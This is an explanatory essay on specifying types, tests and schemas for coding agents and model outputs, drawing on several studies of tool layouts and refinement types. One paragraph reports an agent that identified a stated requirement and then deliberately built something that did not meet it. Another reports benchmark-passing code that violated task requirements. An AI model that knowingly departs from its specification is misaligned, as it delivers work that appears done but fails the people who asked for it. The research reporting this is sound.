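allow(key: Key, now: Seconds, cost: Tokens) -> Decision
Decision: allowed, retry_after, remaining
```

A checker that treats `Seconds` and `Tokens` as separate types would reject a call that swaps the time and cost arguments. But `Tokens` still allows zero and negative numbers, and the contract doesn't define `retry_after` for a request that needs more tokens than the client can ever hold.

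Two developers could reasonably build this in different ways. One might raise an error for any cost that is zero, negative or above the capacity. The other might always return a decision, allowing requests with a zero or negative cost without changing the balance, and denying requests above the capacity with an infinite retry time.

In the slides' test, six agents each built the contract: two running Claude Haiku, two Claude Sonnet, one Claude Opus and one GPT-5.5. Each build then ran the same sequence of 22 events.

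| Request | What the six builds did | What the author required |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 0 | 6 allowed it, with no effect | Reject it before touching the balance |
| Cost −1 | 5 allowed it, and 4 raised the balance above the capacity | Reject it before touching the balance |
| Cost 10, capacity 5 | 5 returned a finite retry time | Deny it and mark it as never worth retrying |

These results come from applying the ordinary rules to unusual numbers. The contract allows a request if the balance is at least the cost, then subtracts the cost. If the balance is 5 and the cost is −1, the contract allows the request and the balance becomes 6, which is more than the client should be able to hold. Worse, a client with a balance of 2 could send three such requests and have 5 tokens again without waiting, which defeats the limiter.

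The oversized request can never succeed, because it needs 10 tokens and the balance never rises above 5. Yet the obvious formula for the waiting time, the shortfall divided by the refill rate, gives (10 − 5)/1 = 5 seconds. A scheduler that uses this result could retry every five seconds indefinitely. Once other software depends on such a result, correcting it becomes a breaking change.

The slides attribute the agreement between the builds to shared conventions. A simpler explanation for the costs of 0 and −1 is that the builds followed the text. Read literally, the contract requires the limiter to allow both requests, so an agent that rejected them, as the author intended, would have departed from the specification. The contract leaves only the retry time open. An audit therefore has to look for cases where the existing rules give an answer the author doesn't want, as well as cases where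 they give none.

### Three rules and the types that carry them

After the audit, the author settles three cases:

| Rule | Case | Options | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | The cost is zero or less | An error, or a result marked invalid | Reject the request before it reaches the limiter |
| R2 | The cost exceeds the capacity | An error, a finite retry time, or no retry | Deny it as never retryable, and the scheduler must not queue it |
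| R3 | Two calls have the same time | Follow the order of the calls, or leave it open | Follow the order of the calls |

New types carry the first two rules. In shortened form:

```
PositiveTokens:  number > 0                                  (R1)
Request:         key, now, cost: PositiveTokens
Allowed:         remaining
Denied:          remaining,
                 retry_after: SecondsUntilRetry | NeverRetry (R2)
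Decision:        Allowed | Denied
```

`PositiveTokens` is a refinement type, and `Decision` has become a sum type. A caller that tries to create a `PositiveTokens` from 0 or −1 gets an error before it can call the limiter. The limiter can use `NeverRetry` to report that waiting won't help, instead of a special number that a caller might mistake for a real time.

The type for R2 allows the right answer but doesn't require it. A limiter that denied the oversized request with a five-second retry delay would still return a well-typed `Denied`. The slides therefore add a test, which sends a request of size 6 to a limiter with a capacity of 5 and passes the result to the scheduler. The test checks that the result contains `NeverRetry` and that the scheduler has queued nothing.

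Only a test can check R3, because the rule concerns two calls and each of these types describes only one. Suppose a client with 5 tokens makes two requests at the same moment, one needing 3 tokens and the other 4. Whichever request the limiter handles first will succeed, and the other will fail. The requests and decisions are well-typed in either case, so the test has to make both calls and see which one succeeds.

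Some choices are still open after this. In the full code, the time has the type `MonotonicTime`, which is named for a clock that never goes backwards. Checking a single value can't establish that the clock never goes backwards, and none of the three rules covers a call whose time is earlier than the last one. The `PositiveTokens` check rejects values of zero or less, but it also accepts Python's special "not a number" value, because every such comparison with that value is false.

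The author then puts the rules into the coding prompt and asks for one test per rule, a test that runs the limiter and the scheduler together, and a list of contradictions. In the slides' example of the resulting report, the tests for all three rules pass, but the agent has found another file, `batcher.py`, that assumes every denied request has a finite retry time. That conflict exists only because of R2, and the author now has to decide whether to keep the old behaviour for that caller or change the caller.

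### What agreement between builds shows

All six builds accepted a cost of 0, which was wrong by the author's standard. A majority vote would have confirmed the error. As with repeated runs of a single model, agreement between builds doesn't show that they match her intent.

Yao and colleagues checked a much larger sample of 4,487 attempts by recent models that had passed the tests in five coding benchmarks, and found that 1,545 (34.4%) violated a requirement of the task. Attempts at the same task often failed for the same reason. On three of the benchmarks, another method found 72.4% of the violations at 15.4% of the cost. The method was to write new tests for each task, audit a random sample of attempts, and rerun the tests on the rest.

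That 34.4% leaves out cases where Yao and colleagues blamed the prompt. In one of these, a program had to accept entries such as `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`, with a format before the colon and a file after it. The prompt didn't make clear what to do if the file name also contained a colon. Many of the agents' programs couldn't handle such names, and the official tests never included one. The suggested repair is to split each entry at its first colon only, which is the kind of rule an audit should produce.

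Disagreement between builds is more informative than agreement. If two builds treat the same input differently, either the text leaves that case open or one of the builds is faulty, and the author should look at it either way. Disagreement can therefore add cases to her list, but agreement is no reason to remove one.

The rate-limiter case is a teaching demonstration, with six builds from four models. The slides report no second round in which the agents built the retyped contract, so the case doesn't measure whether the new types reduced the errors. One author also chose the required behaviour, and another might treat a cost of zero as a harmless request that does nothing.

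### How well models find the gaps

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reviews earlier work reporting that agents fixed more software issues when they could ask follow-up questions, but still had trouble detecting what was ambiguous. Newer models do fairly well when they can ask. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and questioned a simulated client who knew the full requirements. One copy of the agent then built the software, while another answered questions about what the client wanted. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5% on the 512 questions, and its software passed every test on 67% of the tasks.

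The 87.5% probably overstates how well the model finds gaps. The agents had instructions to ask about critical details, and the request and accompanying files already contained some of the requirements. GPT-6 Astra also helped identify the requirements behind the questions, which may have favoured it.

In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from the client's first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. This suggests that an early audit can catch many missing requirements, but the author should expect to add rules later.

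The 87.5% and 67% figures are not comparable, because a task counts as passed only if everything works. A model with an independent 87.5% chance of meeting each of five requirements would meet all five only about half the time, so the gap between the figures doesn't show that the model failed to build what it had understood.

*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) gives more direct evidence that an agent can identify the right behaviour and then not build it. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash was extending a Python library that converts data into typed objects. It considered an approach that met a stated requirement, then chose one that didn't, to keep an error that the task had not asked it to keep. Two of the task's 69 tests failed as a result. An author should therefore attach a test to every rule she records, including rules that a type already expresses.

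## Choosing how much to express in types

Once an author has decided on a rule, she can leave it in prose, write a test for it, or build it into a type. Types range from a bare list of fields to a complete formal specification. Stricter types rule out more interpretations, but she has to know more about the task to write them, and they are more likely to exclude something she wanted.

For example, a shop might use a model to handle refund requests and send its output straight to the payment software. A customer writes, "One of the lamps in 4417 arrived broken. Can I have my money back?" Order 4417 was for two lamps at £40 each, plus £5 for delivery. The table below lists the options from weakest to strongest, and its fourth column shows misreadings that each option allows but the next rules out.

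| Option | In the refund task | A misreading it removes | A misreading it leaves | What the author must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fields | An order, an outcome and an amount | Apologising without deciding anything | An outcome of "probably fine" | What the payment software needs |
| Enumeration | The outcome is approve, refuse or refer | An outcome of "probably fine" | Taking 4417 for a customer number | Every outcome that can occur |
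| Distinct identifiers | An order number is not a customer number | Taking 4417 for a customer number | Paying 40 pence instead of £40 | Which kinds of reference the records use |
| Units of measure | The amount is in pounds | Paying 40 pence instead of £40 | Refusing, but still giving an amount | Which unit each program expects |
| Sum type | Approved with an amount, refused with a reason, or referred with a name | Refusing, but still giving an amount | Approving a refund of −£40 | Which fields belong to which outcome |
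| Refinement type | The amount is above zero and at most £500 | Approving a refund of −£40 | Refunding £400 on an £85 order | Limits that hold for every request |
| Dependent type | The amount is at most what the customer paid for this order | Refunding £400 on an £85 order | Refunding both lamps when one broke | How the limit depends on the order |
| Full formal specification | Rules fix the outcome and amount for every request | Refunding both lamps when one broke | Following a rule that the author got wrong | The whole refund policy, with its exceptions |

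The order is approximate. A sum type isn't really stronger than a unit, and an author can use either without the other.

A *dependent type* is a type that mentions a value. Here the permitted amounts depend on the order, so the limit is £85 for order 4417 and might be £12 for the next one. Dependent types overlap with refinement types. For example, LiquidHaskell, a tool that adds refinement types to the programming language Haskell, lets a condition refer to a function's other inputs (Domínguez and Spiwack, 2025, *Refinement-Types Driven Development*). In practice, the two approaches differ mostly in how the conditions are proved. LiquidHaskell passes its conditions to an SMT solver, a program that automatically checks whether any values would break them. In dependently typed languages such as Agda and Lean, programmers often have to write the proofs themselves.

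Gamboa, Reese and colleagues (2025), in *Usability Barriers for Liquid Types*, describe how the automatic check works. The checker turns each branch of a program into a logical condition, and if the solver finds a counterexample, the check fails. For example, the shop might deduct a £5 return fee, so that the refund is the price paid minus 5, while the type requires a refund of at least zero. The checker then has to establish that

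$$\text{paid} > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{paid} - 5 \geq 0$$

The solver finds a counterexample, such as an item that cost £3, and the programmer learns of the mistake before the program handles any requests. The same method can't check a model's answer, which doesn't exist until the program runs, so software has to test each answer as it arrives.

Someone who only writes output schemas can still use most of the scale. OpenAI's guide to making replies fit a schema, *Structured Outputs*, covers enumerations, alternative forms, text patterns and numerical limits. Each limit is a constant, so a schema can express "at most £500" but not "at most what the customer paid", unless the shop generates a new schema for every order.

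### Units and the Mars Climate Orbiter

On 23 September 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because two programs on the ground used different units. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the error. The spacecraft regularly fired its thrusters to slow the flywheels that controlled its orientation. After each firing, one program calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file, which the navigators used to work out the spacecraft's path. The program wrote the impulse in pound-seconds, but the navigators' software read it as newton-seconds.

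One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so an impulse of 10 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 2.25. The navigators underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45. Each error was small, but the firings happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected. The last planned course correction aimed to bring the spacecraft within 226 km of Mars. Engineers later redid the calculation with the right units and got 57 km, which was below the lowest altitude the spacecraft could survive, 80 km.

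A document that defined the file already unambiguously required newton-seconds, but the programmers of the ground software did not follow it. If the file had accepted only values of type `NewtonSeconds`, and the program had produced `PoundSeconds`, a type checker would have rejected the program until someone added a conversion. This protection depends on the first label being right, because a program would still have passed the check if a programmer had entered a thruster's performance in pounds and labelled it as newtons.

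The files also had format errors, which engineers found, and which kept the navigators from using the files for the first four months of the flight. The navigators began using corrected files in April 1999 and noticed within about a week that the numbers seemed to understate the firings, but nobody found the cause before the spacecraft reached Mars. A refinement type would probably not have helped, because 2.25 is as ordinary an impulse as 10.

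NASA lists eight contributing causes besides the wrong unit, including poor communication between teams, too few navigators and inadequate testing of the ground software. A unit type could have removed the root cause, but an end-to-end test from thruster to trajectory might have caught it too.

A schema for a model can put the unit next to the number. One of OpenAI's examples has a temperature field that allows −130 to 130 and a unit field that allows F or C. Because the same limits apply to both units, a model that reads 68°F and returns 68 with the unit C passes the check, even though 68°C is hotter than any air temperature a weather station has recorded. A separate form for each unit, with its own limits, would catch that error, but it wouldn't catch a model that turns 20°C into 20°F, since both are ordinary temperatures.

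### Where stricter types stop helping

The customer with the broken lamp asked for her "money back". She might mean the price of one lamp or of the whole order, and the shop might or might not refund the delivery charge. That gives four plausible amounts:

| | Without delivery | With delivery |
|---|---|---|
| One lamp | £40 | £45 |
| Both lamps | £80 | £85 |

The refinement type removes none of these, because all four are above zero and below £500, and the dependent type removes none because all four are within the £85 the customer paid. These types do remove amounts such as −£40 and £400, but a capable model would rarely choose those after reading this message. For this request, the sum type is the last one that removes plausible readings. The stricter types don't help the model interpret the request, though they may still be worth having to protect against a misplaced decimal point.

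One sentence of prose would determine the refund amount as well as a full formal specification would: refund the price of the damaged items, and refund delivery only if every item is damaged. The refund is then £40.

The author can also ask the model to return a list of the damaged items, chosen from the items in the order, instead of an amount. Ordinary code would look up the prices and apply the delivery rule. The model would only have to work out which items the customer is complaining about, which is the part that requires understanding language. This list is just an enumeration, near the weak end of the scale, but together with the delivery rule it removes £45 and £80 from the table, which the dependent type could not.

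If a stricter type would rule out only readings the model is unlikely to follow, it is worth adding only where a misreading could do serious damage.

### Types that are too narrow

Another customer writes, "My lamp arrived broken. Could you send me a new one?" He wants a replacement, but the model can only approve, refuse or refer a refund. If it approves £40, the answer passes every check on the scale up to the dependent type, and the customer gets money instead of a lamp.

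OpenAI warns in its guide that a model may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the schema, because it always tries to follow the schema. Microsoft gives an example in its documentation for TypeChat, a library that turns requests in ordinary language into data of declared types. If someone asks a coffee shop's bot for "two tall trees" and the schema offers only drinks, the model may order two tall lattes without mentioning the change.

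Experienced programmers also make their types too narrow. In *Programs and Proofs in Practice*, Backx, Juhošová and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 users of dependently typed languages and watched them work. One exercise was to take a valid, partly filled Sudoku grid, add a player's number, and decide whether the grid was still valid. Some of the experts first defined a type that contained only valid grids. They then found that they couldn't represent the grid after an invalid move, which the program had to examine. Most participants ended up with a plain grid and a separate function that checked it.

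The refund task has the same problem. If the author applies the limit "at most what the customer paid" to the customer's request as well as to the shop's decision, a demand for £200 on an £85 order has no valid representation. The model must then alter the amount or leave it out, and the shop loses the evidence it needs to refuse. The limit should apply only to approved refunds. In general, types for incoming requests should be loose enough to record a bad request, while types for actions can be much stricter.

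### Escape values

An *escape value* is a permitted output that indicates a request doesn't fit the types. Microsoft recommends adding an "unknown" category to a schema and reports, without giving figures, that models readily put out-of-domain requests there and invent far fewer answers as a result. According to AI Engineer's account of a 2023 talk on TypeChat, the category can also hold just the part of an order that the model could not match, while the schema keeps the recognised part. A customer who asks for a latte and two tall trees can still get the latte, and the bot can ask about the rest.

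For developers, an escape value is usually a small change. Microsoft's *Introducing TypeChat* describes adding new kinds of request by adding types to a discriminated union, which is another name for a sum type. In the refund task, the author could add a fourth form:

```
Approved:     amount
Refused:      reason
Referred:     colleague
NotARefund:   customer_text
```

OpenAI instead suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a fixed sentence when the input doesn't suit the task. A separate output form for these cases is probably safer when another program reads the output, because that program might treat an empty amount as a refund of zero.

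Microsoft also advises developers to let models depart slightly from the types, for example by using free text instead of a fixed list of values. Free text preserves an unusual request, such as a half-full cup, but the next program has to interpret it. A fixed list with an escape value for anything else keeps ordinary requests easy to process and still preserves unusual ones.

The drawback is that the model may use the escape value for requests it could have handled. Say 1,000 messages arrive and 20 of them are not refund requests. If the model uses the escape value for 18 of those 20, it avoids 18 wrong answers. If it also uses it for 5% of the other 980, staff have to deal with 49 messages unnecessarily. These rates are invented, but the comparison is general. Let $c$ be the share of requests that don't fit, $e$ the rate at which the model correctly uses the escape value on them, and $f$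 the rate at which it wrongly uses it on the rest. If a wrong answer costs $W$ and an unnecessary referral costs $H$, the escape value pays for itself when

$$c\,e\,W > (1-c)\,f\,H$$

With the numbers above, a wrong answer has to be at least 2.7 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The formula slightly overstates the downside, because the model would have got some of the 49 requests wrong anyway.

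Programmers misuse such exits too. In the programming language Obsidian, types stop a program from accidentally losing track of valuable assets, and the `disown` operation lets it give one up deliberately. In the user study *Can Advanced Type Systems Be Usable?* (2020), some participants misused `disown`, which weakens the protection the types provide. The study recommends more training or a change to the language.

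The author can make an escape value harder to overuse by requiring the model to copy the words that don't fit, as the `customer_text` field does. She can also use separate values for requests that are out of scope and requests that lack information. If a customer asks for a refund but forgets to give an order number, the right response is to ask him for it. A single "unknown" category would group him with someone asking about opening hours.

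### Complete formal specifications

At the top of the scale, the author could state the whole refund policy in logic and have software prove that a program follows it. In *The Specification Spectrum*, Livshits (2026) argues that this only shifts the work, because someone must first write a complete and flawless formal description of what the program should do. Livshits argues that for a messy real-world application, this description is often much harder and longer to write than the program itself, and calls this problem *specification inversion*. Programmers usually work out what they want while they write the code, so a line of specification probably takes more thought than a line of code.

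Livshits offers no measurements, and the argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. Two short conditions specify sorting completely, and most sorting programs are longer than that. The argument fits a refund policy much better. The policy might refer to reasonable wear, or let staff make exceptions for loyal customers, and a formal version would have to define both. Even a perfect formal version could not establish whether the lamp in a customer's photograph is broken.

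A proved program also has to work with unproved software, such as the databases, caches and JSON parsers that Livshits mentions. The largest Lean project the essay lists is the language's own compiler, at 150,000 to 200,000 lines, and the others run to tens of thousands. All took a great deal of manual work.

### Strong types at a few boundaries

The essay recommends combining models with strong types, tests of general properties, and formal proof of selected parts, and concentrating on the boundaries between components. NASA's investigators similarly recommended an audit of all data passing between the navigation and spacecraft teams for the Mars Polar Lander, which was still in flight.

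In the refund task, the obvious place to use types is where the payment software accepts a decision. An error there costs money, every refund passes through that point, and the most important conditions are short. Plain text will usually do elsewhere, such as in the model's summary of a complaint.

Refinement types can't express every condition that matters at such a boundary. Domínguez and Spiwack, who favour using them in everyday programming, show this with a compiler routine that must avoid giving two different variables the same name. They wrote refinement types for the routine, then deliberately introduced a bug by removing a renaming step. The bug broke the rule that a name already in the set of names in use must never be added again, but LiquidHaskell reported no errors. That rule is about what the program does over time, and their types described only the sets and expressions involved.

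They fixed the problem with an *abstract type*, whose contents other code can reach only through approved functions. A single function now checks a name, changes it if necessary and adds it to the set, and no other code can do any of these steps separately. The shop could use the same technique to avoid refunding a lamp twice. The rule against double refunds, like the rule for simultaneous calls to the rate limiter, involves more than one event. Only one function could create an approved refund, and it would check the order's remaining balance and reduce it in the same step.

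A small special-purpose language can also serve as a boundary. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026) describes one for testing systems that run on several servers. A model translates a plain-English scenario into the language, whose types require it to choose a client before describing that client's action. If the model gets the order wrong, the compiler reports an error at that step, and the model can correct it. The compiler would still accept a scenario that swaps two servers' clock times, just as type checking misses swapped arguments in a planning goal.

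The article relies on its author's experience and reports no comparison with other methods. It warns that designing and maintaining such a language takes a lot of work, and that the first version of any specification is only a hypothesis. An alternative that takes less work is to give a library clear, well-named types and let the model write ordinary code with them.

### How usable strong types are

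Gamboa and colleagues interviewed and observed 19 developers using LiquidHaskell, 12 of whom were new to it, and identified nine barriers to using it. Several involved the tool, such as confusing error messages and a difficult installation. Others would affect anyone who writes strong types. In trial sessions, one exercise that required finding a complex condition took over 30 minutes, so the researchers dropped it and gave later participants the conditions in words.

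Even then, several new users wrote conditions that were too weak. One had to specify a function that removes an item from a queue and required only that the queue become shorter, so a function that emptied the queue would pass. The right condition is that the queue becomes shorter by exactly one item. An experienced user made a worse mistake by adding a definition that contradicted another. Every property in the program then passed the check, because anything follows from a contradiction.

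The Sudoku exercise given by Backx and colleagues suggests that expertise doesn't solve the problem of choosing how much to express. Most of the experienced users designed elaborate types and made less progress than four students with a two-week introduction to the language. The students used almost none of its advanced features and proved little or nothing. The comparison is a little unfair because two of the three experts had only 45 minutes, while the students had an hour. Several participants described looking for a "sweet spot", which depended on the problem and the language.

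These studies are small and involve people writing types for fairly difficult programs. Domínguez and Spiwack concede that the technology isn't ready for ordinary use. One experienced LiquidHaskell user told Gamboa and colleagues that coworkers used it only for simple conditions on a function's inputs and results, not for full proofs. The limit on an approved refund is one of these simple conditions. It needs only a comparison between two numbers, which a developer can write in any language without a solver.

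## Laying out types for a model to read

Once an author has decided what her types should contain, she still has to write them down in some form. For the refund task, she could give the model three tools or one:

```
three tools:  approve(order, amount)
              refuse(order, reason)
              refer(order, colleague)

one tool:     decide(order, Approved(amount) | Refused(reason)
                            | Referred(colleague))
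```

Both forms allow the same decisions, and a short program could translate any call in one form into the other. The names are only labels to a type checker. If the author replaced `refuse` with `fn_2` everywhere, the payment software would work as before.

A language model receives the declaration as text, so the word "refuse" affects its output, and the position of the field `reason` may too. Two equivalent declarations leave the same set $W$ of well-typed readings, but the probability $p(r)$ that the model follows a given reading $r$ can differ between them. The layout also determines what the model has to write, and the model may pick the right action but get the form of the call wrong.

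### One action, many equivalent tools

In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how much these choices matter. They started with 168 tools in 12 domains, such as heating, calendars and car navigation, and 2,748 requests that each need one to six calls. They then rewrote the tools in equivalent ways. Their software translates each call back into the original form, and a run succeeds only if its actions exactly match the required ones. If a call doesn't fit the schema, the model gets an error message and can try again. About 50,000 checks with known solutions found three errors in the rewriting software before the models ran, and none afterwards.

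One tool sets a thermostat. Here it is in its original (native) form and two others, all shortened:

```
native:  set_thermostat(zone, mode: heat | cool | ..., temperature)

merged:  execute(operation: set_thermostat | set_temp_range | ...,
                 set_thermostat::zone, set_thermostat::mode,
                 set_thermostat::temperature,
                 set_temp_range::heat_to, ...)

split:   set_thermostat_mode_heat(zone, temperature)
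         set_thermostat_mode_cool(zone, temperature)
         ...
```

To heat the upstairs to 21 degrees, the model fills in three arguments in the native form. In the merged form, it names the operation in one argument, then has to find that operation's three fields among many others. In the split form, choosing the tool also chooses the mode, so the model fills in only two arguments.

The study used nine rewriting operators:

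| What changes | Operators |
|---|---|
| How the tools divide up the work | Merge tools; split a tool |
| How a single tool looks | Nest its arguments inside an object; rename it; remove descriptions; reorder arguments |
| How many calls an action takes | Open a transaction, write each argument, then commit; look up a reference first; ask for the list of arguments first |

These and the native form made 32 variants in total. Nine open-weight models ran on all 32, and two closed models, gpt-6-luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, ran on 13.

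Across the eleven models, success ranged from 0% to 97%, and no variant was best for every model. Gemma-4-12B completed 79% of the tasks with the native tools, but none when each domain's tools were merged as shown above. The closed models varied less, but the gap between equivalent schemas still reached 32 points for each of them.

### One tool or several

Merging tools generally hurt success more than splitting them. Merging all the tools in a domain lowered the nine open models' success by a median of 19 points, while splitting them into up to 10.6 times as many tools mostly preserved it.

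A merged tool needs somewhere to put the arguments of all its operations. Liu and colleagues tried three arrangements. The *flat* one is the list of prefixed fields above. The *nested* one has an operation name and a single object containing every field that any operation uses. The *union* one has a separate object for each operation, and the model chooses an operation by filling in its object. Here are the results for four of the models:

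| Model | Success with native tools | Flat merge | Nested merge | Union merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | −79 points | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | −41 | −45 | −74 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | −1 | −33 | −22 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | −1 | −64 | −2 |

The nested merge lowered every open model's success by 19 to 73 points. Wrapping a single tool's own arguments in an object never changed success by more than 4 points, so nesting alone doesn't explain the drop. A likelier explanation is that the nested merge lists fields from different operations side by side without showing which go together. For example, `heat_to` appears beside `zone`, `mode` and `temperature` but belongs to a different operation. The nested form was also the shortest, at about 830 tokens per domain against 1,300 for the flat form and 1,815 for the union, so a shorter schema isn't necessarily easier for a model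 to read.

The union is the closest of the three to a sum type, because each operation keeps its own fields. It worked well for some models and very badly for others. Separate tools also work like a sum type, since the model picks one tool and fills in only that tool's arguments, and they are the safer choice for most models.

In many failures on merged tools, the model chose the right action but called `set_thermostat`, which was no longer the name of a tool, so these failures were not misreadings. When the researchers carried out such calls instead of rejecting them, Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 69 points on the fully merged variant. Adding one sentence to the prompt about how to call the merged tool raised Qwen3-4B from 36% to 64%. However, the small pilot study *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) found that schemas reduced format errors but no run completed its task.

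An author who has to merge tools should group related operations. In one test that merged all 168 functions into twelve tools, seven of eight models scored 6 to 46 points higher when the functions were grouped by domain than when they were grouped at random. Giving the groups meaningful names instead of names like `group_01` added at most 10 points. The author should also use the same argument arrangement throughout, because catalogues that mixed the three arrangements usually scored below the average of catalogues that used only one.

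Spreading one action over several calls is even riskier. Qwen3-4B fell from 77% to 28% when it had to open a transaction, write each argument separately and commit, and to 7% when it had to request the list of arguments first. Some models did much better. Qwen2.5-32B scored 77% with transactions, about the same as with the native tools.

The same layouts caused trouble on most of the existing benchmarks that the researchers rewrote. On BFCL, a test of tool calling, Qwen3.5-27B lost 67 of its 73 points with a full merge, although it had lost only one point on the researchers' own tasks. The benchmark runs gave no error messages or second attempts, which may explain part of the difference.

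### What training repairs

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to handle different tool layouts. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of seven variants raised its success rate from 36% to 79% on fully merged tools, and from 7% to 75% on the variant where it must ask for the arguments. Its success rate did not fall on any of the twelve variants tested. Training on the native tools alone did little to improve its performance on the hard variants.

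The gains didn't extend far beyond the trained variants. In a separate experiment with supervised fine-tuning, success rose by 14.6 points on the trained kinds of variant and by 8.8 on new combinations of them, but fell by 2.4 on kinds of rewriting the model had never seen. On the existing benchmarks, reinforcement learning added an average of 3 points for trained variants and 0.3 for the others.

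The paper concludes that training fixes a model's failures on a variant only if the training data include that variant. One of its results is an exception, since fine-tuning on transactions alone also raised success on fully merged tools from 37% to 75%, but this kind of transfer was hard to predict. An author who uses an off-the-shelf model rarely knows which layouts its training covered, so a conventional layout is the safer choice.

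### Notation

People often describe types to models in JSON Schema, which surrounds every field with braces, quotation marks and keywords. An alternative is to use ordinary program declarations as the prompt. Mars, Sivasothynathan and colleagues (2024), in *Meaning-Typed Programming*, built this into a programming language. The programmer writes a function's signature and leaves its body to a model:

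```
calc_age(birth: date, today: date) -> int by gpt4()
```

The compiler collects the names, types and comments, and the system builds the prompt from them when the program runs. The idea is that programmers already choose names other people can understand, so much of the explanation is in the code.

Irugalbandara (2024), in *Meaning Typed Prompting*, brought the idea to ordinary Python. A type in the prompt looks like this:

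```
Person(first_name: str, last_name: str,
       yob: int - Year of Birth, likes: list[str])
```

The words after the dash explain an abbreviation that the model might otherwise misread. The model replies in the same notation, and a library called Semantix turns the reply into a Python object.

The paper claims that this method beats existing frameworks on accuracy, reliability, consistency and token use, but its detailed results are weaker. They compare Semantix with several tools that use JSON Schema, all running GPT-4o-mini. F1 combines the share of answers that were right with the share of right answers found, and 1 is perfect:

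| Tool | Classifying commands: F1 | Tokens | Finding personal details: F1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantix | 0.723 | 366 | 0.774 | 730 |
| Fructose | 0.742 | 704 | 0.789 | 952 |
| OpenAI structured outputs | 0.714 | 315 | 0.746 | 1,126 |

Fructose was slightly more accurate than Semantix on both tasks, and OpenAI's tool used fewer tokens on the first. Semantix led on both only in a combined score that weights accuracy and token use equally. Its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 92.0% to 94.0% when the model reasoned freely before putting its answer into the required form.

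The experiment also changed the notation, the prompt and the output format together, so it can't show whether the field descriptions helped. JSON Schema also supports such descriptions. The results suggest that a compact notation can work about as well as JSON Schema, often with fewer tokens, at least for one small model from 2024.

### Names and comments

Names and descriptions partly duplicate each other. In the tool-schema study, Qwen3-4B did as well without descriptions as with them, and lost only 2 points when the tools had names like `fn_1748c5` but kept their descriptions. An author should still provide both, because other models did much worse with only one. Opaque names halved Qwen2.5-7B's success rate, from 54% to 27%, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 23 points lower on BFCL without descriptions.

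Even with good names, a type doesn't explain how to choose among its values. Later work on meaning-typed programming concentrates on this gap. Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Less, Smile More*, describe a writing assistant that sends each revision request to one of two agents, `PLANNER` or `WRITER`. A user asks it to rewrite a text for infrastructure engineers. That sounds like a job for the writer, but the developer wants the planner to handle any change of audience. Both answers have the right type, so the developer has to state the rule, and she can attach each part of it to the item it concerns:

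```
route_revision:  if unsure whether the plan must change, choose PLANNER
PLANNER:         changes to goal, audience or outline,
                 even if the wording changes too
WRITER:          changes to wording or style only
```

In a customer-service application, Dantanarayana and colleagues compared different sets of comments:

| Comments | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 21.9% |
| Four on routing | 85.6% |
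| Those four, plus two on facts that a reply must contain | 91.0% |
| Comments on everything | 64.7% |
| Function-level descriptions | 36.8% |

Adding to the best set a comment that repeated a function's purpose gained only another 0.2 points. Commenting everything gave a worse result, which is consistent with the earlier finding that models follow each requirement less reliably as a prompt grows. An author should therefore write comments where the types leave a choice open and omit those that restate a name. In the refund task, `refer` and any escape value need comments because their names don't explain when to use them.

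The effect of a comment's position is less clear. Dantanarayana and colleagues recommend putting each comment next to the item it describes, and their selected comments did far better than function-level descriptions. But when Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B with a policy moved from the general instructions to beside the tool it governed, success didn't change.

Keeping the comment beside the item at least makes it easier to find and update. But the same text may also serve as documentation for people, so someone who shortens a description for the manual could delete a rule from the model's prompt without realising it, and no type check would catch the change. Dantanarayana and colleagues avoid this by keeping instructions for the model separate from documentation.

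### Which definitions to include

A large program may define hundreds of types, most of them irrelevant to the task. In *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes*, Blinn, Li and colleagues (2024) use the type system to choose which types to show the model. A *typed hole* is a gap in an unfinished program where the editor can work out the expected type.

In one example, the gap is a function called `update`, in an application for painting with emoji. The function takes a `Model` and an `Action` and returns a new `Model`. Little about these types can be learned from their names, and without the definitions GPT-4 invented plausible but incorrect ones. The editor therefore looks up both definitions, then the definitions of any types they mention, and continues until only basic types such as numbers and text remain. It also lists up to ten existing values or functions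 that could help produce the required type, giving their names and types (their *headers*) but not their code.

Blinn and colleagues tested this on five small applications, in TypeScript and in Hazel, a research language that GPT-4 had barely seen in training. The table gives the average share of tests that GPT-4's code passed:

| What the model saw, besides a comment and a signature | Hazel | TypeScript |
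|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Headers | 0% | 0% |
| Type definitions | 12% | 53% |
| Type definitions and headers | 48% | 73% |
| Both, with up to two rounds of error messages | 76% | 80% |

Headers helped a lot, but only when the type definitions were included. Showing the model all of the application's code, again with error messages, gave similar results (79% and 76%). The selected definitions averaged 890 characters and the full code 1,370, so these programs are too small to show how much selecting definitions would shorten the input for a large one.

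Searching for text similar to the unfinished function did much worse, at 18% and 23%. The search kept retrieving a piece of a to-do application, probably because it contained the words `Model` and `Action`, and GPT-4 often started writing a to-do application instead. Definitions with the right type can mislead too. On two of the five Hazel applications, the smaller model StarCoder2-15B did worse with headers because it used functions that had a suitable type but were irrelevant to the task. Irrelevant code probably affects current models less, and coding agents can open the relevant files themselves, but they still need to find the right definition of a name like `Model`.

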